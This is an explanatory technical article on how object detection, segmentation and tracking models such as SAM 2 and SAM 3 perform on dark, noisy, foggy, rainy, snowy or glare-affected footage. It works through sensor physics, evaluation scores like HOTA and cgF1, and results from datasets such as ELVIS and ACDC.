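# Perception Models on Degraded Input: Darkness, Bad Weather, Low Frame Rate, and the Gap Between Demonstrations and Field Data

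## Perception tasks, degraded input and the scores used

Perception models are computer programs that find, outline and follow objects in images and video. Driver-assistance systems use them to locate pedestrians, and ecologists use them to count animals in footage from wildlife cameras. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that developers typically train and test these models on clean, well-exposed pictures. Performance usually drops when the same models are used at night, in rain, or with a cheap camera that records a few frames per second, and a polished demonstration video gives little warning of this. To judge how large the drop is and what might reduce it, one has to know which task the model performed, how the input was degraded and which score the tester used.

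### One street, several tasks

A camera above a street crossing records a short clip of a cyclist riding past a row of parked cars while a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

Detection means drawing a box around each object and giving it a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. Segmentation marks an object's exact pixels. *SAM2 for Image and Video Segmentation* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) describes its several forms. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so a row of parked cars can merge into one region. Instance segmentation labels each car separately. Video object segmentation follows a chosen object's pixels through a clip without needing its class.

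Tracking also assigns each object an identity that should persist across frames. The cyclist numbered 1 in the first frame should still be number 1 after passing behind a van. Many trackers run a detector on each frame separately, then use motion and appearance to match new detections to known objects. This matching, called association, can go wrong even when every box is in the right place.

### How SAM 2 and SAM 3 follow an object

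In promptable segmentation, a user indicates an object and the model outlines it. The best-known examples are Meta's Segment Anything Models (SAM). With SAM 2, a user clicks on a cyclist in one video frame and receives the cyclist's mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, in that frame and the ones that follow.

In *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024), an image encoder turns each arriving frame into a grid of numerical features. An attention step combines these features with a memory bank, which holds features and masks from earlier frames and compact vectors that summarise the object. A decoder produces the new mask, a small network estimates whether the object is visible, and a memory encoder stores the result for later frames. The bank always keeps the frame that the user marked. It also holds the six most recent frames, with each new one replacing the oldest of the six,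 according to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024).

This design has a weakness on poor footage. The recent masks in the bank are the model's own output, so the model bases each new mask partly on any wrong ones from earlier murky frames. The bank also holds only six recent frames, which cover a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second. After a longer bad stretch, the marked frame may be the only one left in the bank from before the footage degraded.

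SAM 2 needs somebody to point at the object, but SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) accepts a short noun phrase such as "cyclist" and returns every match. Its detector and tracker share one image encoder. The detector searches each frame for the phrase, while the tracker, which is similar to SAM 2, carries existing masks forward from the previous frame. The system then matches these masks to the new detections by overlap. A mask that matches a detection keeps its identity, and a detection with no match starts a new one. At intervals, the system replaces the tracker's masks with confident detections to keep its memory up to date. It also hides any object that the detector has failed to confirm in more than half of the frames since the object appeared. If the detector fails in the dark, the system can therefore hide an object that the tracker is still following correctly.

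One component of the detector estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the frame. Others estimate the probability that each candidate region matches the concept, assuming the concept is present. Each candidate's final confidence is the product of these two probabilities, so a low presence estimate lowers the confidence of every candidate in the frame.

The detector and tracker are separate because detection needs features that all pedestrians share, while tracking needs features that distinguish one pedestrian from another, as Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) explains. The SAM 3.1 update of March 2026 processes up to 16 objects in one pass, whereas SAM 3 made a separate pass for each.

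### Degraded input

Degraded input is sensor data that carries less usable information about the scene than good data would, whatever the cause. At the crossing, fog may obscure the pedestrian, the sensor may add noise, compression may blur the outlines, and a faulty connection may drop frames. Becker and colleagues classify degradations by where they arise (the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing, the transfer) and separately by how they look, because images that look similar can have different causes. Blur from poor focus varies with distance, blur from motion depends on speed and exposure time, and blur from smoothing software is often uniform across the frame. A detector that works on one kind of blur may fail on another.

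The word "usable" makes the definition depend on the task. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) argues that degradation not only lowers visual quality but also changes which information is available and reliable for the task. For example, a frame can be too blurred for reading a number plate but clear enough for finding the car.

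When a model fails on such a frame, the information may be missing from the data, or it may be present in a form unlike the training data. Qiu (2026), writing about image restoration in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, treats these as problems of identifiability and support. Identifiability concerns whether two different scenes could have produced the same image. If they could, even a larger network cannot determine from the image alone which scene it shows, and can only draw on outside knowledge, such as the fact that streets usually contain cars. Support concerns whether the model has relevant knowledge about images of that kind. If it doesn't, the image may still contain enough information, and the gap is in the training. A detector has an easier task than a restorer because it only has to distinguish scenes whose correct answers differ.

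If every pixel in a frame is zero, the frame is identical whether or not a pedestrian is at the crossing. From a million such frames, a detector could learn at most how often pedestrians stand at crossings. A tracker may still place a box in the right spot, but only by forecasting the position from earlier frames. A frame that merely looks black may still contain faint differences in its pixel values. Qiu treats such cases as a matter of stability, since the two scenes produce different images but a little noise is enough to hide the difference. Much dim footage probably falls into this category.

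If anyone can point to the deer at the roadside in a grey, oddly lit infrared image taken at night, the image contains the information needed to find it. If a model trained on daytime colour photographs misses the deer, the likely cause is unfamiliar data, and further training on infrared images, known as fine-tuning, may fix the problem. Using the model without such training is called "zero-shot". A person's failure to find the deer would not prove that the information is missing. Whether an image contains enough information also depends on the task, since the same infrared image can't be used to pick out a red car because it doesn't record colour.

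Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without degraded input. For example, a model may wrongly label a sharp daylight photograph of a species absent from its training data. A click on the animal may still yield a good outline, because outlining requires no name, even when a request for the species by name fails. Carion and colleagues consider it inherently harder to generalise to new concepts than to generalise outlining to new kinds of image. They list specialist terms among SAM 3's weak points, especially in unusual material such as thermal imagery.

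Field data, meaning recordings made with the sensors and in the conditions a system will work with, often mixes these causes within one frame. In a foggy night scene, the distant pedestrian may be missing from the data while the nearer one is visible but paler than anything in the training set, so more training can help only with the nearer one.

The degradation covered here occurs without anyone trying to make the model fail. In an adversarial attack, somebody computes a change to the input to cause a failure, such as a faint pattern over the pixels or a printed sticker on a road sign. A person can usually still make out the scene, so little or nothing is missing, and the pattern is unfamiliar because the attacker searched for one that does harm. A developer can sensibly measure average performance over the weather a system will meet, but the worst case is what matters against an attacker,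 and good results in fog are little evidence of how the model will perform then.

### Scores for boxes and masks

Most of the scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. For a more distant pedestrian whose box is 12 by 30 pixels, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of about 0.09. Testers count a detection as correct when its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

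Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for detection. The tester sorts all detections of one class from most to least confident and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. The average precision for that class is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes, and often also over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

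mAP depends only on the order of the confidences, so a detector can fail in practice without its mAP falling. If fog halved every confidence, mAP would stay the same, but a car that acts only on detections with confidence above 0.5 would ignore every pedestrian.

For segmentation, mIoU is the IoU between predicted and true pixels for each class, averaged over classes. With click prompts there are no classes, so the average is over objects instead. Ravi and colleagues use mIoU for still images and J&F for video. J is the IoU of the masks, averaged over frames. F compares the outlines, combining the share of the predicted contour that lies close to the true one with the share of the true contour that the prediction recovers. J&F is the average of J and F. A mask that covers the cyclist's body but rounds off the arms and handlebars lowers J slightly and F more.

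### Scores for identity and presence

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) introduced the tracking score HOTA, short for Higher Order Tracking Accuracy, in a paper of the same name. At one matching threshold,

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA).

DetA, detection accuracy, is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It doesn't depend on identity numbers, so a tracker can have a near-perfect DetA and still mix up identities. AssA, association accuracy, measures how consistently the tracker maintains identities. For each correct detection, the tester divides the number of detections shared by its predicted track and its true path by the number in either, counting shared detections once. AssA is the average of these fractions over all correct detections. The published HOTA score is an average over 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95.

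In the crossing example, the cyclist and the pedestrian each appear in all ten frames, which makes 20 true boxes. The tracker follows the cyclist without error. It misses the pedestrian in frames 5 and 6, when the pedestrian walks through deep shadow, and assigns a new number when the pedestrian emerges. It has 18 correct detections, two misses and no false alarms, so DetA is 18/20, or 0.90.

Each of the cyclist's ten detections has an association value of 1. Each of the pedestrian's eight detections has a value of 0.4, because it belongs to a track that covers only four of the ten true positions. AssA is therefore (10 × 1 + 8 × 0.4)/18, about 0.73, and HOTA is √(0.90 × 0.73), about 0.81. If the tracker had given the pedestrian the old number again, each of those eight values would have been 0.8.

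| Score | Pedestrian keeps the old number | Pedestrian gets a new number |
|---|---|---|
| DetA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AssA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HOTA | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| MOTA | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| IDF1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The last two rows show older scores that are still common. MOTA is one minus the total number of misses, false alarms and identity changes divided by the number of true boxes. The lost pedestrian adds only one error to that total. IDF1 pairs each true path with at most one predicted track and counts everything outside the pairs as wrong, so the same mistake lowers it heavily. Luiten and colleagues criticise MOTA for overemphasising detection and IDF1 for overemphasising association, and they designed HOTA to balance detection and association.

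AssA can be misleading in poor footage. The two misses in the shadow lowered it even where the pedestrian kept the old number, so a low value does not by itself prove that association failed. The average covers only correct detections, so an object that the tracker never finds does not affect AssA. A tracker that detects only the brightly lit people in a dark street can therefore get an excellent AssA.

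The remaining score, cgF1 (classification-gated F1), belongs to models that take phrases. Carion and colleagues devised it because average precision works badly with tens of thousands of phrases, most of which occur only once in a test set, and because it ignores whether the confidences are usable as they stand. They count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 and compute

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC.

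One factor of cgF1, pmF1, measures how well the model finds and outlines objects in images that contain the named concept. At each IoU threshold, the score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct masks, false alarms and misses. pmF1 averages this score over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The other factor, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), measures whether the model returns a mask when the concept is present and none when it is absent. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no skill. A model with a pmF1 of 0.8 and an MCC of 0.5 has a cgF1 of 40. A model that outlines a "pedestrian" in every frame has a cgF1 of zero regardless of mask quality, which makes cgF1 informative for cameras that mostly watch empty ground.

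For video, the score measures overlap across the whole clip and counts presence once per clip. A variant of HOTA called pHOTA likewise treats each video-phrase pair as a separate test. *The SA-FARI Dataset*, a collection of wildlife-camera video, uses both scores.

All these scores compare a model's output with annotations, which for real footage come largely from people looking at the same recordings. If an annotator cannot see a pedestrian in the dark and has no other sensor or earlier frame to consult, the test set contains no box for that pedestrian, and missing the pedestrian does not lower a model's score.

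## Darkness and sensor noise

During an exposure, each pixel of a camera sensor converts some of the photons that reach it into electrons, and the camera turns the number of electrons into a brightness value. In a dark scene, each pixel collects few electrons, so random errors in the count are large compared with the count. The picture looks grainy, and the random differences between neighboring pixels may be larger than the difference between a faint object and its background.

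### How a dark scene becomes a grainy image

Photons arrive at random. If a patch of road yields 100 photoelectrons per exposure on average, one exposure may yield 92 and the next 107. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so the typical error here is 10. This photon noise, or shot noise, is a property of the light, so better electronics cannot remove it.

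The electronics add read noise when they measure the charge. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) uses the term for all noise that does not vary with the incoming light, including rounding errors and the effect of electrons that heat releases inside the sensor. Those thermal electrons add more noise as the exposure gets longer. For N photoelectrons and a read noise of σ electrons, the two variances add up to N + σ², and the signal-to-noise ratio is

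SNR = N / √(N + σ²).

With σ = 3, the ratio is about 100 at N = 10,000, 9.6 at N = 100 and 2.3 at N = 10. A better sensor helps only a little in very low light. *proto-Lightspeed* (2026) describes an astronomy camera with a measured read noise of 0.29 electrons, which is almost low enough to count single electrons. At N = 10, such a camera would raise the ratio from 2.3 to 3.1, and a sensor with no read noise would reach 3.2.

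The camera then multiplies the signal by a factor called gain, which photographers set through the ISO number, and rounds the result to a whole number. Gain makes the picture brighter but multiplies the noise already in the signal by the same factor. It can still help, because a stronger signal loses less in rounding.

The camera then turns these numbers into an ordinary picture or video by reconstructing colours, brightening dark tones, smoothing away noise and compressing the file. Smoothing averages similar or neighbouring pixels, which cleans up the road surface but can also erase the faint texture of a dark coat. Compression discards fine detail to save space, and at high settings it replaces grain with blocks and smears. But *ILLRAW* (2026) reports that the brightening steps improve detection by distributing brightness more evenly than in RAW images, which are the sensor's unprocessed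 measurements.

### Low light, low contrast and small objects

A detector needs a difference between an object and its background, so darkness alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular object is detectable. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 5% brighter than the road behind it. At N = 100 photoelectrons per pixel, the coat adds 5 electrons per pixel and the noise is about 10, so the contrast-to-noise ratio is about 0.5. In daylight, at N = 10,000, the ratio is 5. If daytime haze reduced the coat's contrast to 0.5%, the ratio would fall back to 0.5 even though the picture is bright. A reflective jacket twice as bright as the road has a ratio of about 2.3 at only 10 photoelectrons per pixel.

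At a ratio of 0.5, a single pixel is nearly useless, but a person covers many pixels. Averaging over n pixels preserves the difference and reduces independent noise by a factor of √n. The table gives the resulting ratio for the 5% coat, assuming the person fills the box and σ = 3.

| Size of the person in the image | N = 100 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 100 pixels | 30 | 7 |
| 4 × 10 pixels | 3 | 0.7 |

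At N = 10, the nearby person is clearly visible, but the person ten times farther away is indistinguishable from the noise. Under street lighting, the light each pixel receives from a surface does not change with distance from the camera, but the number of pixels the person covers falls with the square of the distance, so the pooled ratio is inversely proportional to distance. Under headlights or a camera's own lamp, the light reaching the person also falls with the square of the distance, so the pooled ratio falls at least as fast as the square of the distance grows.

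These figures are optimistic because stripes across whole rows and the blotches left by in-camera smoothing do not average out like independent grain, and because a detector has to learn which pixels to pool. Small objects are also harder to detect even in good light. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested a person detector on photographs taken at many light levels and found an mAP of 11 out of 100 for people in the smallest size group and 57 for those in the largest. For people seen from drones, small size and darkness together can make detection fail almost completely. In *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), three detectors found nobody after a simulated 4.5-stop loss of light, and only 2 of 759 people were detected in real night images.

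### Exposure time and motion blur

A longer exposure collects more photons but smears moving objects across the image. A cyclist at 10 m/s travels 33 cm during a 1/30-second exposure. Cutting the exposure to 1/300 second reduces the smear to about 3 cm and the light to a tenth. If the longer exposure gave 100 photoelectrons per pixel, the shorter one gives 10, and the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 9.6 to 2.3.

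Whether a longer or shorter exposure is better depends on distance. If a person 1.7 m tall spans 100 pixels, a smear of 0.33 m covers about 20 pixels, enough to merge a cyclist's legs or handlebars with the road. For a cyclist ten times farther away, the smear covers 2 pixels, and noise is the bigger problem. One exposure setting has to work for both distances. If the camera moves, as on a car or drone, parked cars and kerbs smear as well.

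Frame rate also limits exposure time, since a camera recording 30 frames per second cannot expose each frame for longer than 1/30 second. A wider aperture collects more light without adding motion blur, but it keeps less of the scene in focus.

### Infrared light at night

Wildlife cameras and many security cameras have lamps that light the scene at night with near-infrared light, often at a wavelength of around 850 or 940 nanometres, which the sensor records and people barely notice. A nearby animal may reflect enough of this light for a sharp image with little noise. Thermal cameras instead record the heat that objects emit, so they need no lamp.

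The infrared lamp does not restore colour, so colour cues are available only in daytime, as *The continuing search for a better mouse trap* (2025) notes for a low-cost camera for small mammals. Shades of grey can also mislead, because a fabric or leaf that looks dark to the eye may reflect infrared strongly. *Is conservation AI ready?* (2026) lists infrared illumination, vegetation, camera placement and posture among the conditions that make species classifiers less reliable at new sites, but it does not isolate the effect of the lamp. Night scores for a current segmentation model are available on the SA-FARI wildlife videos.

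Infrared lamps also have a limited range. In *Fox on the Run* (2025), which compared camera traps, a budget camera recorded only one predator, an otter in daylight. The researchers took this as support for their assumption that poor night range contributed to the camera's misses, though a single sighting is weak evidence. A better camera in the same test had the opposite problem and produced 14 overexposed images, which the researchers attribute to infrared flash bouncing off something nearby, such as a snowbank.

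### Separating noise from unfamiliar brightness

A detector can fail on a dark image because noise hides the object or because the pixel values are lower than any in the training data. Pais and colleagues separated these causes by darkening real photographs in software. They converted RAW images to electron counts, reduced the counts in a way that reproduces photon noise, and converted the result back into image files. They simulated a series of light levels for 500 brightly lit people. They made one version with the gain unchanged, which left the image darker, and another with the gain raised to restore the usual brightness, as a camera's automatic settings would.

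| Average electrons per pixel on the person | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 30 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 11 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

At 3 electrons, multiplying the signal raised the score by 20 points. Gain cannot restore missing photons, so photon noise did not cause that part of the loss. Unfamiliar brightness probably caused most of it, and rounding may have contributed, since at low gain 3 electrons can amount to only one or two brightness steps in the file. Noise caused most of the remaining loss of about 10 points. Blur did not contribute, because the darkened copies were as sharp as the originals. Pooling over many pixels allowed the detector to keep two thirds of its score at a light level where, with σ = 3, each pixel's signal is weaker than its noise.

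The darkened images appear realistic. When Pais and colleagues matched them to real low-light photographs by brightness and person size, mAP was 31 on the synthetic images and 30 on the real ones. However, testing only on the real photographs would not have revealed the collapse. mAP on those photographs stayed between 28 and 35 across ten bands of light level, including the darkest, at 3 to 34 electrons. The camera had adjusted its gain, and the people in each band differed in size and surroundings.

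In *Multi-Object Tracking in the Dark*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared well-lit and dark video of the same scenes. They placed two identical cameras behind a beam splitter, which sends the same view to both, and put a dark filter in front of one. Annotators drew boxes on the well-lit video, and the same boxes labelled the dark video, including people nobody could have labelled there. Both cameras used a 10-millisecond exposure, so motion blur was slight and equal in the two videos.

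A detector trained on the well-lit video had an mAP of 37.0 on well-lit frames and 3.1 on dark ones. Training the same detector on dark video raised its dark score to 16.9, and training on both raised it to 17.9. Adding dark video to the training data thus recovered about 15 of the 34 points lost. Noise is the most likely cause of the other 19, although a different detector or more dark training video might recover some of them.

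Wang and colleagues also tested association separately by giving the tracker the correct boxes. When it matched objects by appearance alone, its association accuracy (AssA) was 77.1 out of 100 in good light and 32.1 in the dark. Matching by motion alone scored 79.5 in both conditions, because the motion model uses only the boxes, not the pixels, and the boxes were correct in both. A tracker can rely on motion at night, but only while the detector keeps supplying boxes.

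A filter dims the whole scene evenly, whereas a street at night has headlights, lamps and deep shadow. Adding dark video to the training data raised the tracking score HOTA from 28.0 to 34.6 on six videos recorded at night without the filter, and from 13.8 to 28.9 on the filtered test videos. The lack of dark training data therefore appears to have lowered the score less on the real night videos than on the filtered ones.

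### ELVIS: training on synthetic dark video

Little labelled dark video exists for segmentation, so *ELVIS* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, December 2025) creates it from ordinary video. Its task is video instance segmentation, in which a model must classify, outline and track every object in a clip.

The synthesis follows the steps inside a camera. The software converts each frame to values proportional to light and multiplies them by 2^ε, so that ε = −3 leaves an eighth of the light. It then blurs the frame with an elongated, rotated Gaussian kernel, which stands in for motion blur and poor focus together. Finally it adds photon noise, read noise, rounding noise and the horizontal or vertical bands that some sensors produce at high gain. In compact form,

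dark video = H ∗ (2^ε × original video) + noise,

where H is the blur kernel and ∗ means applying it across the frame. Nine numbers control the whole process. Lin and colleagues left out compression and in-camera denoising because these vary from camera to camera.

Choosing realistic values for the nine numbers is the difficult part, because public videos rarely come with measurements of the sensor's noise. Lin and colleagues trained a small network, VDP-Net, to estimate these values. They degraded clean clips with random settings and trained the network to recover the settings from the degraded clips. They then ran it on four collections of real low-light video and stored its estimates. When training a segmentation model, they used the stored estimates to darken clips from YouTube-VIS 2019, a standard collection of labelled video.

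ELVIS also adds a second output branch, an enhancement decoder, to the segmentation model. During training, the decoder reconstructs the original well-lit frame from the model's internal features. This is meant to make those features represent the scene rather than the noise.

Lin and colleagues evaluated the method on three datasets. The first is the YouTube-VIS validation set, which they darkened with their own software. The second, ELVIS-S, has five real dark videos with 50 hand-labelled frames each. The third, LMOT-S, is the larger of the two real sets and has 88 short clips from Wang and colleagues' filtered videos. Lin and colleagues labelled these clips by running the original Segment Anything Model on the matching well-lit frames, with the existing boxes as prompts.

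Three segmentation systems were retrained on synthetic dark video and compared with and without the decoder. On the synthetic set, with the smaller image encoder, the decoder raised average precision (AP, out of 100) from 36.4 to 37.2 for MinVIS, from 39.1 to 41.0 for GenVIS and from 38.8 to 42.5 for DVIS++. On LMOT-S, the corresponding gains were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 points.

The next table compares ways of running GenVIS on real dark video. The first three brighten the footage with a separate enhancement model, then pass it to a GenVIS that wasn't trained on dark video.

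| Method | AP on ELVIS-S | AP on LMOT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening with SDSD-Net | 46.7 | 2.5 |
| Brightening with DarkIR | 55.9 | 3.8 |
| Brightening with StableLLVE | 57.3 | 3.9 |
| Retraining on synthetic dark video | 54.5 | 6.6 |
| Retraining plus decoder (full ELVIS) | 58.0 | 6.7 |

Lin and colleagues report an advantage of at least 2.8 points over brightening on real low-light video, but that holds only for LMOT-S. On ELVIS-S, the margin over StableLLVE is 0.7 points, measured on five videos. Nearly all of the benefit on LMOT-S comes from retraining. On ELVIS-S, retraining alone does worse than the two better brightening methods, and the decoder makes up the difference.

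The clearest evidence about unfamiliarity comes from Lin and colleagues, who retrained GenVIS, without the decoder, on videos darkened with random settings. Its AP on ELVIS-S was 39.9, compared with 54.5 when the settings were ones VDP-Net had estimated from real footage. Both training sets had plenty of darkness, but the random settings often produced the wrong kind. On LMOT-S the scores were 4.7 and 6.6, though the second may have been helped by the fact that one of the four collections used for the estimates was the source of LMOT-S.

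Darkness explains only part of the very low LMOT-S scores. Even on the matching well-lit frames, the standard GenVIS had an AP of only 11.7. The clips contain 31.5 objects on average, compared with 1.7 in the YouTube-VIS validation set, and the systems often swap identities when objects cross. The fall from 11.7 to 6.6 is a rough estimate of the AP still lost to noise after retraining, because the two versions of GenVIS were trained differently. The LMOT-S clips contain little blur, and Lin and colleagues did not measure segmentation with the blur step removed, so blur's share of the loss can't be determined from their scores.

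### A street camera by day and by night

Most tests in real darkness have no matching daylight test. *DPTrack* (2025), for example, describes a drone tracker that reached 70.7% precision on night footage, the highest of the trackers compared. Without a daytime score for similar flights, it is impossible to tell how much darkness reduced its precision.

*Real-Time Urban Traffic Monitoring System Based on Edge Computing* (2026) compares day and night video from a camera about 9 m above a street with yellow sodium lamps in Ayacucho, Peru. One of the researchers reviewed video of 200 consecutive vehicles by day and 200 by night.

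| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles detected at least once | 194 of 200 | 185 of 200 |
| Average frames before the tracker lost or changed an identity | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| False vehicle detections per hour | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The loss is modest compared with the collapses in the filtered and synthetic videos, but the task is also undemanding because a vehicle looks large from 9 m, the lamps are on, and one detection during the whole crossing counts as success. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to dark-coloured vehicles whose outlines disappear against the road because contrast is low relative to noise. They also mention colour shifts under the sodium lamps, which are unfamiliar to the model, and expect training on night images from the site to help. They tested neither explanation and did not measure blur.

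Traffic speed may also explain the shorter tracks. The street is congested by day, so vehicles may cross the view faster in the evening and appear in fewer frames.

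## Rain, snow, fog and glare

Bad weather can spoil a camera's picture even when there is plenty of light, because water or ice in the air, on the road or on the lens blocks light from the scene or mixes it with other light. Many self-driving vehicles also carry lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from how long the echoes take to return. Radar does the same with radio waves, which in cars are usually about 4 millimetres long. Both work in the dark because they supply their own signal, but bad weather affects each differently.

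### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. The standard equation for the brightness of a pixel in fog is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that arrives directly. It depends on the distance d and on β, which measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. At β = 0.02 per metre, t is exp(−2) at 100 m, so 13.5% of the object's light arrives directly.

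Fog adds the same amount of light to the image of two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference in their brightness is multiplied by t. Suppose a coat has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the road behind it 40 and the fog 200. The table gives the values at β = 0.02.

| Distance | Direct light left | Coat | Road | Difference | Lidar light left after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
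| 10 m | 82% | 85 | 69 | 16.4 | 67% |
| 50 m | 37% | 148 | 141 | 7.4 | 13.5% |
| 100 m | 13.5% | 181 | 178 | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 200 m | 1.8% | 197 | 197 | 0.4 | 0.03% |

At 10 m the fog has little effect. At 200 m the coat and the road round to the same pixel value, and the pedestrian has practically vanished from the data. At distances in between, a small difference remains, so a model trained on foggy images may still find the pedestrian. Fog therefore removes distant objects first, and those are already the smallest in the image.

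The equation assumes uniform fog and uniform daylight. At night, a car's headlights light the nearest droplets most strongly, creating a bright veil in front of the camera.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the surviving share is t². If β is the same for the laser, about 1.8% survives the round trip to an object at 100 m, not counting the normal weakening with distance. Droplets close to the sensor also return echoes, which can register as objects. Radar loses very little signal because fog droplets are far smaller than its wavelength, but it gives only a coarse outline of a pedestrian and cannot detect lane markings.

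### Rain

A raindrop falls at several metres per second, so it leaves a streak several centimetres long during a 1/100-second exposure. Streaks hide small patches of the scene, but they appear in different places in each frame, so the next frame usually shows the hidden patches. Distant rain merges into a haze that affects the image much like thin fog.

A drop on the lens or windscreen degrades the image for longer, because it stays in place until a wiper or the wind removes it. It distorts and blurs everything behind it. At 30 frames per second, a drop that covers a cyclist for half a second affects 15 frames, more than the six recent frames in SAM 2's memory bank.

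Wet roads cause perception errors even after the rain has stopped. They reflect light like partial mirrors, so a detector may draw a box around a car's reflection, and glare can hide painted lines. Lidar receives fewer echoes from a wet road because a laser pulse that strikes it at a shallow angle mostly bounces away from the sensor. Tyres also throw up spray, which hides the vehicle behind it and which lidar may record as a solid object.

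Heavy rain weakens a radar signal more than fog does because raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength. The loss is usually modest over ordinary driving distances, though a film of water on the radar's cover adds to it.

These problems need different remedies, because wipers can clear drops from a sensor but can't remove spray or reflections farther away. Gordon (2026), in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo uses customised wipers, its own imaging radar and live weather maps that help its cars avoid flooded roads.

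### Snow

Snowflakes fall more slowly than rain and block more light. A flake near the lens can appear as a white blob large enough to cover a distant car. Lidar picks up echoes from individual flakes, while dry falling snow has little effect on radar.

Snow on the ground is a separate problem because it hides lane markings and kerbs even on a bright, clear day. Neither lidar nor radar can detect the paint underneath, so a vehicle has to rely on a map, roadside objects or the tracks of other cars. The white background also differs from the training data if a model was trained on images of bare ground. This may partly explain why Project Maven, a US military programme for finding objects in aerial images, reportedly did much worse in snow.

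Snow that sticks to a camera or lidar can block it completely. A radar signal may pass through a thin, dry layer, but wet snow or slush weakens it considerably.

### Glare

Fog, rain and snow obstruct light on its way to the sensor, while glare exposes the sensor to too much light. Each pixel can record light only up to a maximum, and anything beyond that is not recorded.

Suppose a pixel saturates at 10,000 electrons. A road facing the low sun would produce 20,000, and a coat 5% brighter would produce 21,000. The camera records 10,000 for both, so the coat is missing from the data and, as with an all-black frame, more training would not help. An exposure one-tenth as long would record 2,000 and 2,100 electrons and keep the difference, but it would also reduce the signal from a pedestrian in shadow from 100 electrons to 10. Some cameras therefore combine a short and a long exposure.

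Bright light also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which spreads a pale veil over the surrounding pixels. The veil lowers contrast as fog does, but its effect doesn't depend on the object's distance, so a pedestrian 5 m away can disappear as easily as one at 100 m.

Lidar filters out most light that differs in wavelength from its laser, but sunlight shining straight into the receiver adds noise and shortens the lidar's range. Sunlight does not affect radar. The US road-safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software covers sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

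### Two collections of real bad weather

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains 4,006 labelled street images, about a thousand each from fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded them with an ordinary action camera while driving through Switzerland. Each recording has only one of the four conditions, so the fog images were taken in daytime without rain. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense.

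They also drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each bad-weather image with a clear one of the same place. The pairs let annotators label things that the weather hides. Annotators first labelled the bad-weather image alone, leaving doubtful pixels blank. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. A separate mask marks every pixel whose label changed, so testers can tell which parts of the image were unclear to a person. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image. The clear images help most with roads and buildings, because cars and pedestrians had moved by the second drive.

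Sakaridis and colleagues tested DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, after training it on clear-weather street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Its mIoU was 50.0 in rain, 45.7 in fog, 42.0 in snow and 25.0 at night. When they trained a separate copy on ACDC images of each condition, the scores rose to 73.5, 68.7, 70.5 and 59.2 respectively. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from unfamiliar data, although training on ACDC also adapted the network to Swiss roads and the dataset's camera.

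Even with the specialised copies, roads and pavements had their lowest IoU in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to snow cover making the two look alike. IoU for the person class was 78.2 in snow, 70.8 in rain, 67.4 at night and only 53.5 in fog. The researchers explain that fog reduces contrast, and distant people already cover few pixels. The average over 19 classes does not show that fog was worse than night for people, the class that matters most to a driver.

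*AVisT* (Noman, Al Ghallabi and colleagues, 2022) has a category for glare, which ACDC lacks, and also covers splashing water, smoke, sandstorms and low light. It contains 120 YouTube videos with about 80,000 labelled frames and 18 kinds of difficulty. A tracker receives a box around one object in the first frame and has to follow that object for 22 seconds on average. Where fog or darkness hid an object's edges, the annotators enhanced the image or used the object's movement between frames to place the box.

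The usual score on AVisT is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the share of frames in which the IoU between the tracker's box and the true box exceeds the threshold. The best tracker in 2022 scored 56.0 out of 100 on AVisT and 70.1 on LaSOT, an established general tracking test. In *SFDATrack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a tracker to artificial darkness, fog and rain, and it scored 60.9 on AVisT, the best in their comparison.

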